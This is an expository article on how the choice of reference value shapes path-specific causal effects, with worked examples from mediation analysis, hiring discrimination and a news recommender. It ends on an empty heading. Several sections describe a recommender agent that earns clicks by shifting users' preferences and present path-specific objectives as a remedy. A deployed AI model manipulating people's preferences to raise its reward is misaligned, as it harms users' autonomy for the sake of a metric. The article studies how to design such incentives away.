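# Choosing the baseline for blocked causal paths

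## Why a blocked path needs a reference value

A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on an outcome that travels along some causal paths and not others. Medical statisticians estimate such effects to learn how a treatment works. Researchers on discrimination use them to separate the legitimate routes by which gender can affect a hiring decision from the illegitimate ones. In AI safety, they help designers build agents that gain nothing by influencing certain parts of the world, such as a person's preferences. Each use requires measuring the effect against a baseline, which is a reference action, policy or state. The baseline determines what the other, blocked paths transmit. A causal graph does not specify the baseline, so someone has to choose it, and different choices can give different effects.

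Consider a system that recommends articles and receives a reward for each click. It can collect clicks by showing people what they already like, and it can collect more by changing what they like. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, open with this case: a recommender can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their tastes. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw the troubling part as a chain from recommendation to human preferences to reward. Adding an arrow for the clicks that a recommendation earns on its own merits gives a graph with two paths:

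- action → clicks
- action → preferences → clicks

A designer who wants to reward good service but not persuasion would like to count the direct path and block the path through preferences. Deleting an arrow from the graph to block that path leaves one of the underlying equations without a value for one of its inputs.

### Structural models and nested responses

An arrow in a causal graph means only that one variable may depend directly on another. A structural causal model adds the equations. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) uses a version with four parts, $\langle U, V, F, P(u)\rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables of interest, and $U$ is the set of unobserved background variables. For each variable in $V$, $F$ contains a function that computes its value from its parents (its direct causes in the graph) and some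 of the background variables. $P(u)$ gives the probability of each background setting $u$. Each setting represents one person in one situation, and given $u$ and the action, the equations determine everything else.

Here is a small model of the recommender, with made-up numbers. Let $A=1$ if the system shows a feed of articles that provoke outrage and $A=0$ if it shows a mixed feed. Let $Z=1$ if the user has a taste for outrage and $Z=0$ otherwise. Suppose that 20% of users have the taste whatever they see, 30% never acquire it, and the other 50%, the susceptible ones, have it exactly when the system shows them the outrage feed. The number of clicks, $Y$, depends on both feed and taste:

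| | No taste for outrage ($Z=0$) | Taste for outrage ($Z=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed feed ($A=0$) | 4 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Outrage feed ($A=1$) | 5 clicks | 9 clicks |

The intervention $do(A=1)$ sets the feed to 1, regardless of how it is normally picked, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The potential response $Y(1)$ is the value $Y$ then takes for a given user. A susceptible user clicks 9 times under the outrage feed and 4 times under the mixed one. Averaged over all users, $Y(1)$ is 7.8 and $Y(0)$ is 3.8, so the total effect of switching to the outrage feed is 4 clicks.

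A nested response, $Y(a, Z(a'))$, combines two actions. It is the number of clicks if the system took action $a$ while the user's preferences took the value they would have had under action $a'$. The calculation has two steps: solve the model under $a'$ and note the value of $Z$, then put that value into the equation for $Y$ together with $a$. Both steps use the same background setting, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) specifies, so the calculation concerns one and the same user throughout. For a susceptible user $Z(0)=0$, and $Y(1,Z(0))$ is therefore 5. For the whole population, 80% would lack the taste under the mixed feed and 20% would have it, which gives $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 9 = 5.8$ clicks. Correa and colleagues prove the general form of this sum as their counterfactual unnesting theorem, which for this graph reads

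$$P(Y(a,Z(a'))=y)=\sum_z P(Y(a,z)=y,\ Z(a')=z).$$

A susceptible user never sees an outrage feed while keeping the tastes of someone who saw a mixed feed. One can sometimes produce this kind of combination physically, though. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) split smoking into nicotine and smoke. If smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health by other routes, a nicotine patch can separate the two effects, because it gives a person a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. A recommender has no obvious equivalent of the patch, because the same article earns the click and shifts the user's tastes, so the tastes the user would have had with a mixed feed have to come from a model.

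### What deleting an arrow leaves undone

Suppose the designer deletes the arrow from action to preferences. Nothing changes for users who always or never have the taste. For the susceptible half, the equation for $Z$ makes taste depend on the feed, but that input is now missing. $Z$ therefore has no value, and neither does $Y$. The reduced graph is still well formed, but the model is incomplete until a value replaces the missing input.

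Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat each arrow as a wire between two devices and measure its strength by what happens when someone cuts it. Cutting the wire leaves an "open end" at the receiving device, which needs some input before the system's behaviour is well defined. They feed it random values drawn from the sending variable's usual distribution, independently of that variable's actual value. In one of their examples, a vaccine often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to have it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection then corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention.

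This differs from filling the blocked path with a reference action. Janzing and colleagues choose it because they want a measure that treats all values of the cause alike. Mediation analysis (the study of how effects pass through intermediate variables) instead compares an "active" value with a "reference" one. The researchers grant that this distinction is natural in a drug trial, where taking the drug means leaving the reference state.

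In the recommender example, the average number of clicks depends on which reference value the cut arrow receives. Suppose the system shows the outrage feed. If the arrow receives the mixed feed instead, 20% of users have the taste and the average is 5.8 clicks. If the designer picks the arrow's value at random at the platform's normal rates, with outrage 40% of the time, 40% of users have the taste and the average is 6.6 clicks. If the arrow receives the outrage feed, the average is 7.8 clicks, the same as with no block.

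Someone who cuts several arrows into the same variable and fills the open ends with random values must also choose between independent draws and draws that keep the old correlations. Janzing and colleagues use independent draws and show why with an example of two binary causes that are always equal and an effect that is 1 only when they differ. If the replacement values stay correlated, they are also always equal, so the effect remains 0 and cutting both arrows changes nothing.

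### Pearl's definition

The general definition of a path-specific effect comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013) starts from a problem with the usual way of isolating an effect, which is to hold other variables constant. Holding preferences constant would stop them from changing for any reason, while blocking the action's influence on them would stop only the changes the action causes. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Removing this side effect would still leave patients with headaches unrelated to the drug, so it differs from setting every patient's headache to zero.

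His construction therefore switches paths and leaves the variables free to vary. Choose a set of permitted edges, $g$, and a reference value $x^*$ for the cause $X$. Sort the parents of each variable into those that reach it by a permitted edge and those that do not. Then rewrite each equation $f_i$ as

$$f_i^*(pa_i,u;g)=f_i\big(pa_i(g),\ pa_i^*(\bar g),\ u\big).$$

The first argument contains the parents on permitted edges, at their new values. The second contains the other parents, at the values they would have had in the original model under $X=x^*$. The path-specific effect of changing $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$ is the total effect of that change in the rewritten model. For the recommender, with only the arrow from action to clicks permitted, this is $Y(a,Z(a'))-Y(a')$, known in mediation analysis as a natural direct effect. With outrage as the action and the mixed feed as the reference, it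 is $5.8-3.8=2$ clicks, half of the total effect.

A longer graph shows why the rule applies edge by edge. In Pearl's example $X$ affects $Z$, both $X$ and $Z$ affect $W$, and both $Z$ and $W$ affect $Y$. One can think of a feed, a taste, the time a user spends on the site, and clicks. The effect of interest runs along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Neither $Z$ nor $W$ can stay constant, because both have to change for the effect to pass. The rewritten equations are

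$$z=f_Z(x,u_Z),\qquad w=f_W(z,x^*,u_W),\qquad y=f_Y(z^*(u),w,u_Y),$$

where $z^*(u)$ is the taste the user would have had under the reference feed. Taste thus appears twice, with its new value in the equation for time on the site and its old value in the equation for clicks.

Pearl notes that data cannot determine the effect when a variable is doubled in this way, even if the background variables are all independent of one another. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) traces this failure to a variable that would have to behave as if under two different actions at once. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) rule out such cases by requiring that no permitted path share its first edge with a blocked one. The two-path recommender meets this condition, but Pearl's longer example does not. Someone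 who knew every equation in the model would not face this problem, since they could compute the effect for any reference value, but they would still have to choose one.

Different blocked paths can also have different reference values. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) mentions a generalisation, path interventions, in which different paths carry arbitrary values of the action. The usual convention is a special case. Nabi and Shpitser describe it as turning the treatment off along the paths that are not of interest. This suits a drug with a placebo, but it suits a recommender less well because a mixed feed also influences taste.

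### Influence diagrams and the incentive to control

So far, an analyst has varied the action. When an agent chooses its own actions, the graph needs to show which variable it chooses and which it tries to increase. A causal influence diagram represents the first as a decision node (here, the feed), the second as a utility node (clicks), and everything else, including preferences, as chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it acts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) attaches structural equations to every node except the decisions. A policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, supplies the equations for the decisions and turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model.

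With this apparatus they define an instrumental control incentive, a reason for an agent to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has such an incentive over a variable $X$ if, in some situation it might observe, there is an alternative action $a$ such that for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}\mid pa]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa].$$

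Here $pa$ is what the agent observes, and $U_{X_a}$, another nested response, is the utility it would get if it acted optimally while $X$ took the value that $a$ would have produced. In the small model, the outrage feed maximises clicks, at 7.8. If users instead had the preferences they would have had under the mixed feed, the outrage feed would get 5.8 clicks, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over preferences.

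The restriction to values that some action would produce is deliberate. An older notion, the intervention incentive, counted a variable whenever the agent could gain from manipulating it arbitrarily. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this includes events the agent has no feasible way of causing.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a graphical test. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. The test doesn't require knowing the equations. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues remark that incentives in general can be identified without fully understanding the system's internal workings. No equations can create the incentive without such a path, but when the path exists, some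 equations create it and others may not. For example, if the 9 in the table were a 5, the outrage feed would remain the best choice but earn 5 clicks whatever the user's taste. The incentive would disappear, even though the path through preferences would remain and taste would still matter under the mixed feed.

Deleting the arrow from action to preferences removes the path and with it any incentive over preferences in the modified model. Path-specific objectives use this idea to reward an agent only for effects along permitted paths. Preferences then need an input to replace the action, and any input that does not depend on the agent's action passes the test. The mixed feed, a random draw from the platform's usual mix, and a constant outrage feed all pass. Detecting the incentive did not require choosing a baseline either, because a single alternative action that makes a difference is enough.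 A baseline must be chosen to quantify the permitted effect or to train an agent on the result.

### What the choice involves

The most obvious decision is which action or policy to use as $a'$. For the recommender, it could be a mixed feed, a feed in order of publication, articles picked at random, an empty page, or whatever the platform showed last year. Each would leave users with somewhat different tastes. When the agent acts repeatedly, the formulas in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) require a reference value for each treatment in the sequence.

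For a sequence of recommendations, the analyst must also choose when the reference course begins. Suppose the system has shown the outrage feed for a year and many susceptible users have acquired a taste for it. If the reference course starts today, the calculation takes their present tastes as given and measures only what the next recommendation adds. If it starts on the system's first day, the calculation assigns them the tastes of people who never saw the feed.

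The choice of baseline then needs a justification, and the source of that justification is less clear. In a drug trial, it comes from the trial's purpose, since the doctor is deciding whether to give the drug. Farquhar and colleagues observe that a path-specific effect exists for any default action, but that some defaults make more useful comparisons once an agent is optimising the result. Which defaults are useful depends on whether the comparison is meant to predict clicks, protect users from manipulation, or determine if the platform has already changed them.

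## How the reference value changes a direct effect

In a graph with one action, one mediator (the intermediate variable) and one outcome, there is only one path to block and one reference value to choose. Even here, the choice can change the size of a direct effect and reverse its sign. For a change of the cause $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$, Pearl defines two average effects:

$$NDE(x,x^*)=E[Y(x,Z(x^*))]-E[Y(x^*)]$$

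$$NIE(x,x^*)=E[Y(x^*,Z(x))]-E[Y(x^*)]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) holds the mediator $Z$ at its value under $x^*$. For the recommender, the NDE was 2 clicks. The natural indirect effect (NIE) holds the action at $x^*$ and sets the mediator to the value it would have had under $x$.

Pearl calls these effects natural to distinguish them from the controlled direct effect, for which the analyst sets the mediator to the same chosen value for everyone. In his example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A doctor who plans to prescribe a fixed dose of aspirin with the drug needs the controlled direct effect at that dose, while a manufacturer who plans to remove the side effect needs the natural direct effect.

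### Two answers about one employer

Pearl also applies the natural direct effect to discrimination in hiring. He quotes a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. Under that ruling, a discrimination case depends on how the employer would have acted if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl lets $x^*$ be male, $x$ female, $Y$ the hiring decision and $Z$ the applicant's qualifications. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring rate if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

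The size of the direct effect of sex on hiring can depend on whether the calculation starts with men or women. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women hold a certain qualification, because sex affected who received the training. An employer hires 90% of qualified men, 50% of qualified women and nobody without the qualification. It therefore hires 72% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, a gap of 52 points. If it treated men's applications as women's, men's hiring rate would fall by $0.8\times(90-50)=32$ points. If it treated women's applications as men's, women's hiring rate would rise by $0.4\times(90-50)=16$ points. Both calculations measure the direct effect, but the first result is twice the second.

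The difference comes from people who would hold the qualification as men but not as women. Pearl describes his definition as a literal translation of the court's criterion, but for a female plaintiff, keeping everything else the same means keeping the qualifications she has as a woman. The relevant figure for her case is therefore 16 points, which uses women as the reference, rather than the 32 that Pearl's formula gives with men as the reference.

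In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006) describe an experiment that would measure the indirect effect. Researchers take real CVs from men and women, change the stated sex to be the same on every CV, for instance male, and send them to managers. Any remaining gap in hiring between the men and women comes from qualifications. For the invented employer, labelling every CV male would leave a gap of 36 points, and labelling every CV female would leave a gap of 20. These are the amounts left after subtracting the direct effects of 16 and 32 points, respectively, from the total gap.

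### Why the parts don't simply add up

The relation between these figures holds in general. Subtracting and adding the same nested response splits the total effect, $TE$, into two pieces:

$$TE(x,x^*)=\underbrace{E[Y(x,Z(x^*))]-E[Y(x^*)]}_{NDE(x,x^*)}-\underbrace{\big(E[Y(x,Z(x^*))]-E[Y(x)]\big)}_{NIE(x^*,x)}$$

The term after the minus sign is the indirect effect of the reverse change. To measure it, we start with action $x$, keep that action, and move the mediator to the value it would have had under $x^*$. The total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Pearl proves this and also proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses only the sign of its effect, so both identities reduce to the sum of a direct and an indirect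 effect.

A smaller example than the last section's recommender makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Consider a single user of an invented news app. Sports leaves this user calm and politics leaves them agitated. The number of clicks depends on both the content and the mood:

| | Calm | Agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 5 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Politics | 4 clicks | 9 clicks |

Showing sports yields 5 clicks, since the user is calm, and showing politics yields 9, since the user is agitated. The total effect of politics rather than sports is 4 clicks. To find the part that bypasses mood, the analyst has to hold mood at one of its two values:

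| Content that fixes the mood | Direct effect | Indirect effect that completes the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (calm) | $4-5=-1$ | $9-4=+5$ |
| Politics (agitated) | $9-3=+6$ | $3-5=-2$ |

With sports as the reference, politics is slightly less attractive than sports, and the app gains clicks only by agitating the user. With politics as the reference, the content itself adds 6 clicks and the agitation removes 2. Each row sums to 4, as the identity requires. Adding the direct effect from the sports row to the indirect effect from the politics row gives $-3$, which has the wrong sign. Pearl's definitions produce this same pair of effects when sports is $x^*$, so his natural direct and indirect effects do not in general sum to the total effect.

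### Pure and total effects

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, trace the names for these effects to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called the direct effect "pure" when the reference action fixes the mediator and "total" when the new action does. Here the pure direct effect of $-1$ and the total indirect effect of $+5$ add up to the total effect of $4$, as do the total direct effect of $+6$ and the pure indirect effect of $-2$. The word "total" in "total direct effect" and "total indirect effect" does not refer to the total effect.

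Pearl's "natural direct effect" is the pure one, but other researchers use the name more loosely. Gao, Li and Luo (2020), in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect*, write out both decompositions and label the direct part NDE each time. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) shows the choice in its notation by writing the direct effect as $\delta(t)$, where $t$ is the treatment that fixes the mediator. Columbia Public Health's guide *Causal Mediation* notes that an analysis yields one estimate of the natural direct effect, either pure or total. A reader who sees only "natural direct effect" in the results may therefore have to look up the formula to learn the baseline.

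The gap between $+6$ and $-1$ is 7 clicks, the interaction between content and mood:

$$Y(a,Z(a))-Y(b,Z(a))-Y(a,Z(b))+Y(b,Z(b))=9-3-4+5=7$$

where $a$ is politics and $b$ is sports. Gao and colleagues show that this is the ordinary formula for an interaction between two factors, with $Z(b)$ and $Z(a)$ serving as the low and high levels of the mediator. Steen and Vansteelandt express the same thing as a regression equation for the nested response, $5-a-2a'+7aa'$ in this example, where $a$ and $a'$ are now 1 for politics and 0 for sports. The $a$ stands for the content the user sees and the $a'$ for the content that fixes the mood. The pure direct and indirect effects are the coefficients $-1$ and $-2$. The coefficient of 7 belongs to both paths at once, and choosing a reference assigns it to one of them.

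If politics earned 2 clicks from an agitated user instead of 9, there would be no interaction. Politics would earn one click fewer than sports in either mood, so the direct effect would be $-1$ under both references. The indirect effect would be $-2$ under both, and the total effect would be $-3$.

Another response is to report the interaction separately. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) splits what researchers often take as the indirect effect into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. For the news app, this gives a direct effect of $-1$, an indirect effect of $-2$ and an interaction of $+7$. This avoids crediting the 7 clicks to either path, but anyone who wants to reward the app for the direct path alone still has to decide whether to count them.

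A finer breakdown makes the problem worse because the analyst has to choose a reference mood as well as a reference action. Gao and colleagues set out a later, four-way version by VanderWeele, which starts from a controlled direct effect at a fixed level of the mediator, here mood. It separates interaction that requires the action to change the mediator from interaction that does not. The pure direct effect of $-1$ splits into a controlled effect of $-1$ and an interaction of $0$ if the fixed level is calm, but into a controlled effect of $+6$ and an interaction of $-7$ if it is agitated.

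In extreme cases, the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both zero, yet the patient recovers. Pearl describes a similar patient, who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment's direct effect on this patient is zero when the reference is no treatment and equals its full effect when the reference is treatment.

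### When the reference makes no difference

For users who share the same click table, one expression covers all of these cases. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two possible references for the mediator. The direct effects of $a$ rather than $b$ under the two references differ by

$$\sum_z [Y(a,z)-Y(b,z)]\,[P(Z(r)=z)-P(Z(r')=z)].$$

The choice of reference value does not change the direct effect if the action has the same direct effect at every level of the mediator, or if both reference values give the mediator the same distribution. Otherwise, the terms of the sum may still cancel, but only by coincidence. Didelez and colleagues warn that the assumption of no interaction is likely to fail in many practical applications.

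Whether there is an interaction also depends on how one measures the effect. Steen and Vansteelandt note that researchers can express these effects as ratios as well as differences. In the modified table, where politics earns 2 clicks from an agitated user, politics reduces clicks by one in either mood. That is a 20% reduction when the user is calm and a 33% reduction when the user is agitated. The baseline therefore matters if a platform reports percentages, but not if it reports click counts.

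Averages over different users can also hide the interaction. Suppose half the users are like the one above, and the other half stay calm whatever they see. The calm half would click 5 times on sports and 9 times on politics. If something agitated them, they would click 6 times on sports and 3 times on politics. An experiment that randomizes both content and mood would show no interaction, because politics earns 1.5 more clicks on average than sports in either mood. The interaction is positive for users whose mood the content changes and negative for the rest, so it cancels out in the average. But the average natural direct effect is 1.5 with sports as the reference and 5 with politics. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that path-specific effects generally depend on how each person's response to the action relates to that person's response to the mediator, and that we never observe both halves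 of a nested response for the same person.

### References that are neither of the actions compared

The reference action does not have to be one of the two actions being compared. The direct effect of $a$ rather than $b$, with the mediator fixed by a third action $r$, is $Y(a,Z(r))-Y(b,Z(r))$. *Causal mediation with instrumental variables* (2021) follows the usual convention, in which the analyst picks two values to compare and uses one of them to set the mediator.

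Suppose the news app also has a quiz feed, which agitates the original user in a fraction $q$ of sessions. With the quiz as the reference, the average direct effect of politics rather than sports is

$$(1-q)\times(-1)+q\times 6=-1+7q.$$

The direct effect is zero at $q=1/7$. Politics looks worse than sports if the quiz agitates the user less often than that, and better if it agitates them more often, even though the user never sees the quiz during the comparison. The direct effect can also fall outside the range from $-1$ to $+6$. If the quiz instead left the user cheerful, a mood in which sports earns 6 clicks and politics 2, the direct effect would be $-4$.

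Didelez and colleagues generalise this by describing the reference as a regime, a rule for how the mediator comes to have its value. In the ordinary regime, nobody intervenes. In others, someone fixes the mediator, sets it according to what they have observed, or draws it at random from a chosen distribution. The direct effect under a regime $s$ for the mediator is

$$DE_s=E[Y;\,do(x),\,s]-E[Y;\,do(x^*),\,s].$$

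A direct effect can be defined as the difference in outcomes between $x^*$ and $x$ when the mediator is generated in the same way under both. Fixing the mediator at one value gives the controlled direct effect. Drawing it from any known distribution gives a standardized direct effect. The natural direct effect uses the distribution the mediator would have under $x^*$, which the analyst usually doesn't know and has to estimate.

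The term "standardized" here comes from comparisons of death rates. Two towns with the same risk of death at each age can have different overall death rates because one has more old people. To remove this difference, a statistician applies both towns' age-specific rates to a single age distribution, which could come from either town or from a historical population. If one town is safer for the young and the other for the old, the choice of age distribution can decide which town looks healthier.

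An analyst who treats the reference as a regime must say who could carry it out. Didelez and colleagues hold that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if one can conceive, at least in principle, of interventions that would produce it. They agree that such interventions are rarely available, so they consider standardized effects more relevant in practice. Their approach also reveals ambiguities that a formula can hide. Suppose content affects how long a user stays on the app, and time on the app affects both mood and clicks. An instruction to keep the user's mood as it would be under sports doesn't specify whether time on the app should also be as it would be under sports. Didelez and colleagues leave the natural direct effect undefined here until the analyst decides which of the two variables someone could actually control.

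*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) similarly concludes that no real-world intervention can give each person the mediator value they would have had under a different action. It describes "interventional" effects, in which each person instead gets a random draw from the mediator values of similar people under that action. An experimenter could carry out this comparison, but there are still two interventional direct effects, one for each action that could supply the draws. In the population where half the users always stay calm, random draws from everyone's moods would give a direct effect of 1.5 with either reference. The difference between 1.5 and 5 would disappear because the draws don't depend on which users the content agitates.

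### Comparing with what people already receive

Medical researchers often want to compare a treatment or exposure with current practice, in which some people receive it and others don't. Díaz and Hejazi (2019), in *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions*, split the effect measured by this comparison, called a "population intervention effect", into direct and indirect parts. A stochastic intervention changes how likely people are to receive each level of an exposure without assigning everyone the same level, so the method also suits exposures with many categories or continuous values. Their illustrative study examines how participation in a sports team affects children's body mass index, with mediators that include exercise habits and snacks.

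A related measure leaves each person's exposure as it is and changes only the mediator. *A Generalized Fiducial Framework for Partially Identified Treatment Effects* (2025), which credits the idea to Fulcher and colleagues (2020) among others, defines the population intervention indirect effect as $E[Y-Y(A,Z(0))]$. Here $A$ is the exposure each person receives, and $Z(0)$ is the mediator value they would have without exposure. The measure suits harmful exposures such as smoking because it doesn't require imagining that everyone is made to smoke.

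Suppose the news app shows politics in 40% of sessions and sports in the rest. The user then averages $0.4\times9+0.6\times5=6.6$ clicks. If the mix of content stayed the same but the user were always as calm as when shown sports, the average would be $0.4\times4+0.6\times5=4.6$, so the population intervention indirect effect is 2 clicks. Showing sports in every session would give 5 clicks, which is 1.6 fewer than the current mix. Of that difference, 2 clicks come from mood and $-0.4$ from the content itself. These figures use sports as the reference for mood. If politics were the reference instead, the user would always be agitated and would average 5.4 clicks, so the indirect effect would be $6.6-5.4=1.2$ clicks.

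When an intervention changes the mix, the analyst must also specify which sessions it changes. Suppose the app halves its share of politics to 20%, which lowers the average by 0.8 clicks, to 5.8. If it switches half of the politics sessions to sports and each session's mood stays as it was, clicks fall by 1.2. Letting mood adjust then restores 0.4. If the app instead chooses the content of every session afresh, with a 20% chance of politics, clicks fall by 2.04 with mood held as it was, and letting mood adjust restores 1.24. Both methods produce the same mix of content and the same total effect.

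The reference can also be the usual course of events. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) compares forcing $X$ to a value with letting it occur naturally, and measures how far the distribution of the outcome shifts. This method needs no fixed reference value, but its result depends on how often each value of $X$ usually occurs. A difference in averages depends on this too, and the effect of a value appears smaller the more often it already occurs. In the news app, forcing politics in every session raises the user's clicks by 2.4 if politics now makes up 40% of sessions, but by only 0.4 if it already makes up 90%.

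Using present conditions as the reference has a practical advantage, because researchers can observe the mediator values people have now. Díaz and Hejazi show that an experiment that randomizes exposure and mediator is enough to identify the direct part of a population intervention effect, provided the exposure doesn't affect any other variable that influences both mediator and outcome. According to Steen and Vansteelandt, no study design can guarantee that natural effects can be identified.

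### Is there a privileged reference?

The case for a single correct reference is strongest in drug trials, because researchers can actually give people a placebo. Didelez and colleagues point out that everyone in such a trial takes a tablet, so the psychological effect of believing oneself treated is the same for all. But this means the trial measures the drug's chemical effect only in people who have the expectations of someone taking a tablet. If expectations and chemistry interact, the drug could have a different effect on people who don't know they are taking it. The design also fails if the drug has a noticeable side effect, because patients can then guess which group they are in and their expectations differ.

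Usual care is a common alternative, but what it includes varies. Steen and Vansteelandt use a study of job-search training that invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. The natural direct effect of the workshops on depression is their effect when each person's employment status stays as it would have been with the booklet. If the booklet helped some people find jobs, using a control group that received nothing would change the reference employment status and might change the direct effect.

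The argument for using the status quo as the baseline is that a decision changes the current state. If users now see sports and the app is considering politics, the relevant effect is $-1$, the change in clicks from showing politics if it could somehow leave users calm. If users now see politics, the app would lose 6 clicks by replacing it with sports while they remained agitated. Each figure measures a change in one direction, and the present state determines which direction applies. Pearl's practical examples have this form. For example, a firm that plans to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve if the competitor kept behaving as it would without the decision, so the blocked path should carry the value it would have without the decision.

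This justification requires a plan to block the path. Epidemiologists have long debated whether natural effects are relevant to public health, and Naimi and colleagues (2014) list the ambiguous interpretation of such estimates among the main points in dispute. In the hiring case, neither sex is a status quo or a placebo, and whether the figure is 16 or 32 points depends on whose treatment the court asks about. The news app has a status quo, but the app created it. After years of showing politics, the app could use politics as the reference, and the direct effect of its content would then be $+6$ clicks instead of $-1$.

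## A default action inside an agent's objective

Changing the reference for a direct effect changes the reported value, and it can also change the behaviour of an agent trained to maximise that effect. Farquhar and colleagues propose objectives of this kind for agents that could get more reward by manipulating part of their environment. Under a path-specific objective, the agent gets credit only for effects that bypass that part, and a default action determines what value the part takes in the calculation.

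### Which parts of the world to protect

The proposal uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the action. At each step $t$, the state has a robust part, $S_t$, and a delicate part, $Z_t$. For a recommender, $S_t$ might record which users visit and how loyal they are, and $Z_t$ their tastes. The designer is happy to let the agent build loyalty through good service but does not want it to gain by changing users' tastes.

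A state is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate actions). Farquhar and colleagues list five sources of subtlety. People's political views, for example, may have no defensible ranking from better to worse. Where a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to write it down. A reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid a reward, such as one for moving a market price. Finally, a designer may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

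Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula does not protect it. For example, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) note in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a recommender rewarded only for clicks treats users' opinions only as a means to an end. They add that an amoral company might accept this, but its users would object. The designer has to decide which parts of the state are delicate before choosing a baseline, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is partly ethical.

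### The objective and the proof

The definition requires a set of permitted edges $G'$, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions. The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is then

$$U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon)=SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,U,\varepsilon),$$

where $U$ is the total reward over all steps, $\varepsilon$ is the background setting, and $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect. The policy $\pi$ stands in for the choices that the agent currently expects to make later. This reduces a long sequence of decisions to one, which matters because the graphical test for control incentives covers only diagrams with a single decision.

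Farquhar and colleagues prove that, up to an additive constant, the objective equals

$$U_{\pi,Z_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the return from taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, with the delicate state taking the values it would have had under the default action. The constant is the utility of the default action, which is the same for every $a$ and so can't affect the agent's choice. In the news app from the previous section, with sports as the default, the path-specific effect is $4-5=-1$ for politics and $5-5=0$ for sports. Without the constant, the values are 4 and 5. Sports is one click higher in both cases.

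The proof begins by deleting the arrows to each next delicate state from the action and from the robust state, from step $t$ onwards. The arrows from the robust state must be deleted because the action could otherwise affect the delicate state indirectly. For example, a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, a loyal user visits more often, and frequent visits may change what the user likes. After the deletions, tastes can still develop from one step to the next and affect clicks, but they no longer respond to the agent's action.

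With those arrows gone, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so none leads through it to utility. The theorem in *Agent Incentives* then rules out an instrumental control incentive. If the action cannot reach a variable $Z$, then $Z$ has the same value under every alternative action $d$, so $Z_d(\varepsilon)=Z(\varepsilon)$ for every background setting, and replacing $Z$ with $Z_d$ leaves utility unchanged. A control incentive exists only if this replacement changes utility under every optimal policy, so there is none. *Agent Incentives* also notes that a control incentive on $Z$ corresponds to a natural indirect effect of the action on utility through $Z$. A path-specific objective sets that indirect effect to zero and leaves the agent a direct effect to maximise.

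The other half of the proof shows what the agent maximises. In this graph, Pearl's rewritten equations use $Z_{\bar a}$ wherever the delicate state was an input. Solving them with the agent's action set to $a$ gives the return $U_{\pi,Z_{\bar a},a}$ above.

An optimal agent for this objective is an ordinary reward maximiser in the modified model, so its incentives follow from the modified graph. This result applies to real agents only to the extent that training brings them close to that optimum. Even then, the agent may change the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else.

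In their tutorial, Carey and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which reward an agent for keeping the world close to a reference. Both methods can use the same reference, such as the preferences a user would have had after seeing safe content. An impact measure rewards similarity between the user's actual preferences and the reference preferences, so the agent has an incentive to control the actual ones. A path-specific objective calculates the reward from the reference preferences, so the agent has no incentive to influence the user's actual preferences.

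### Two conditions on the filled-in value

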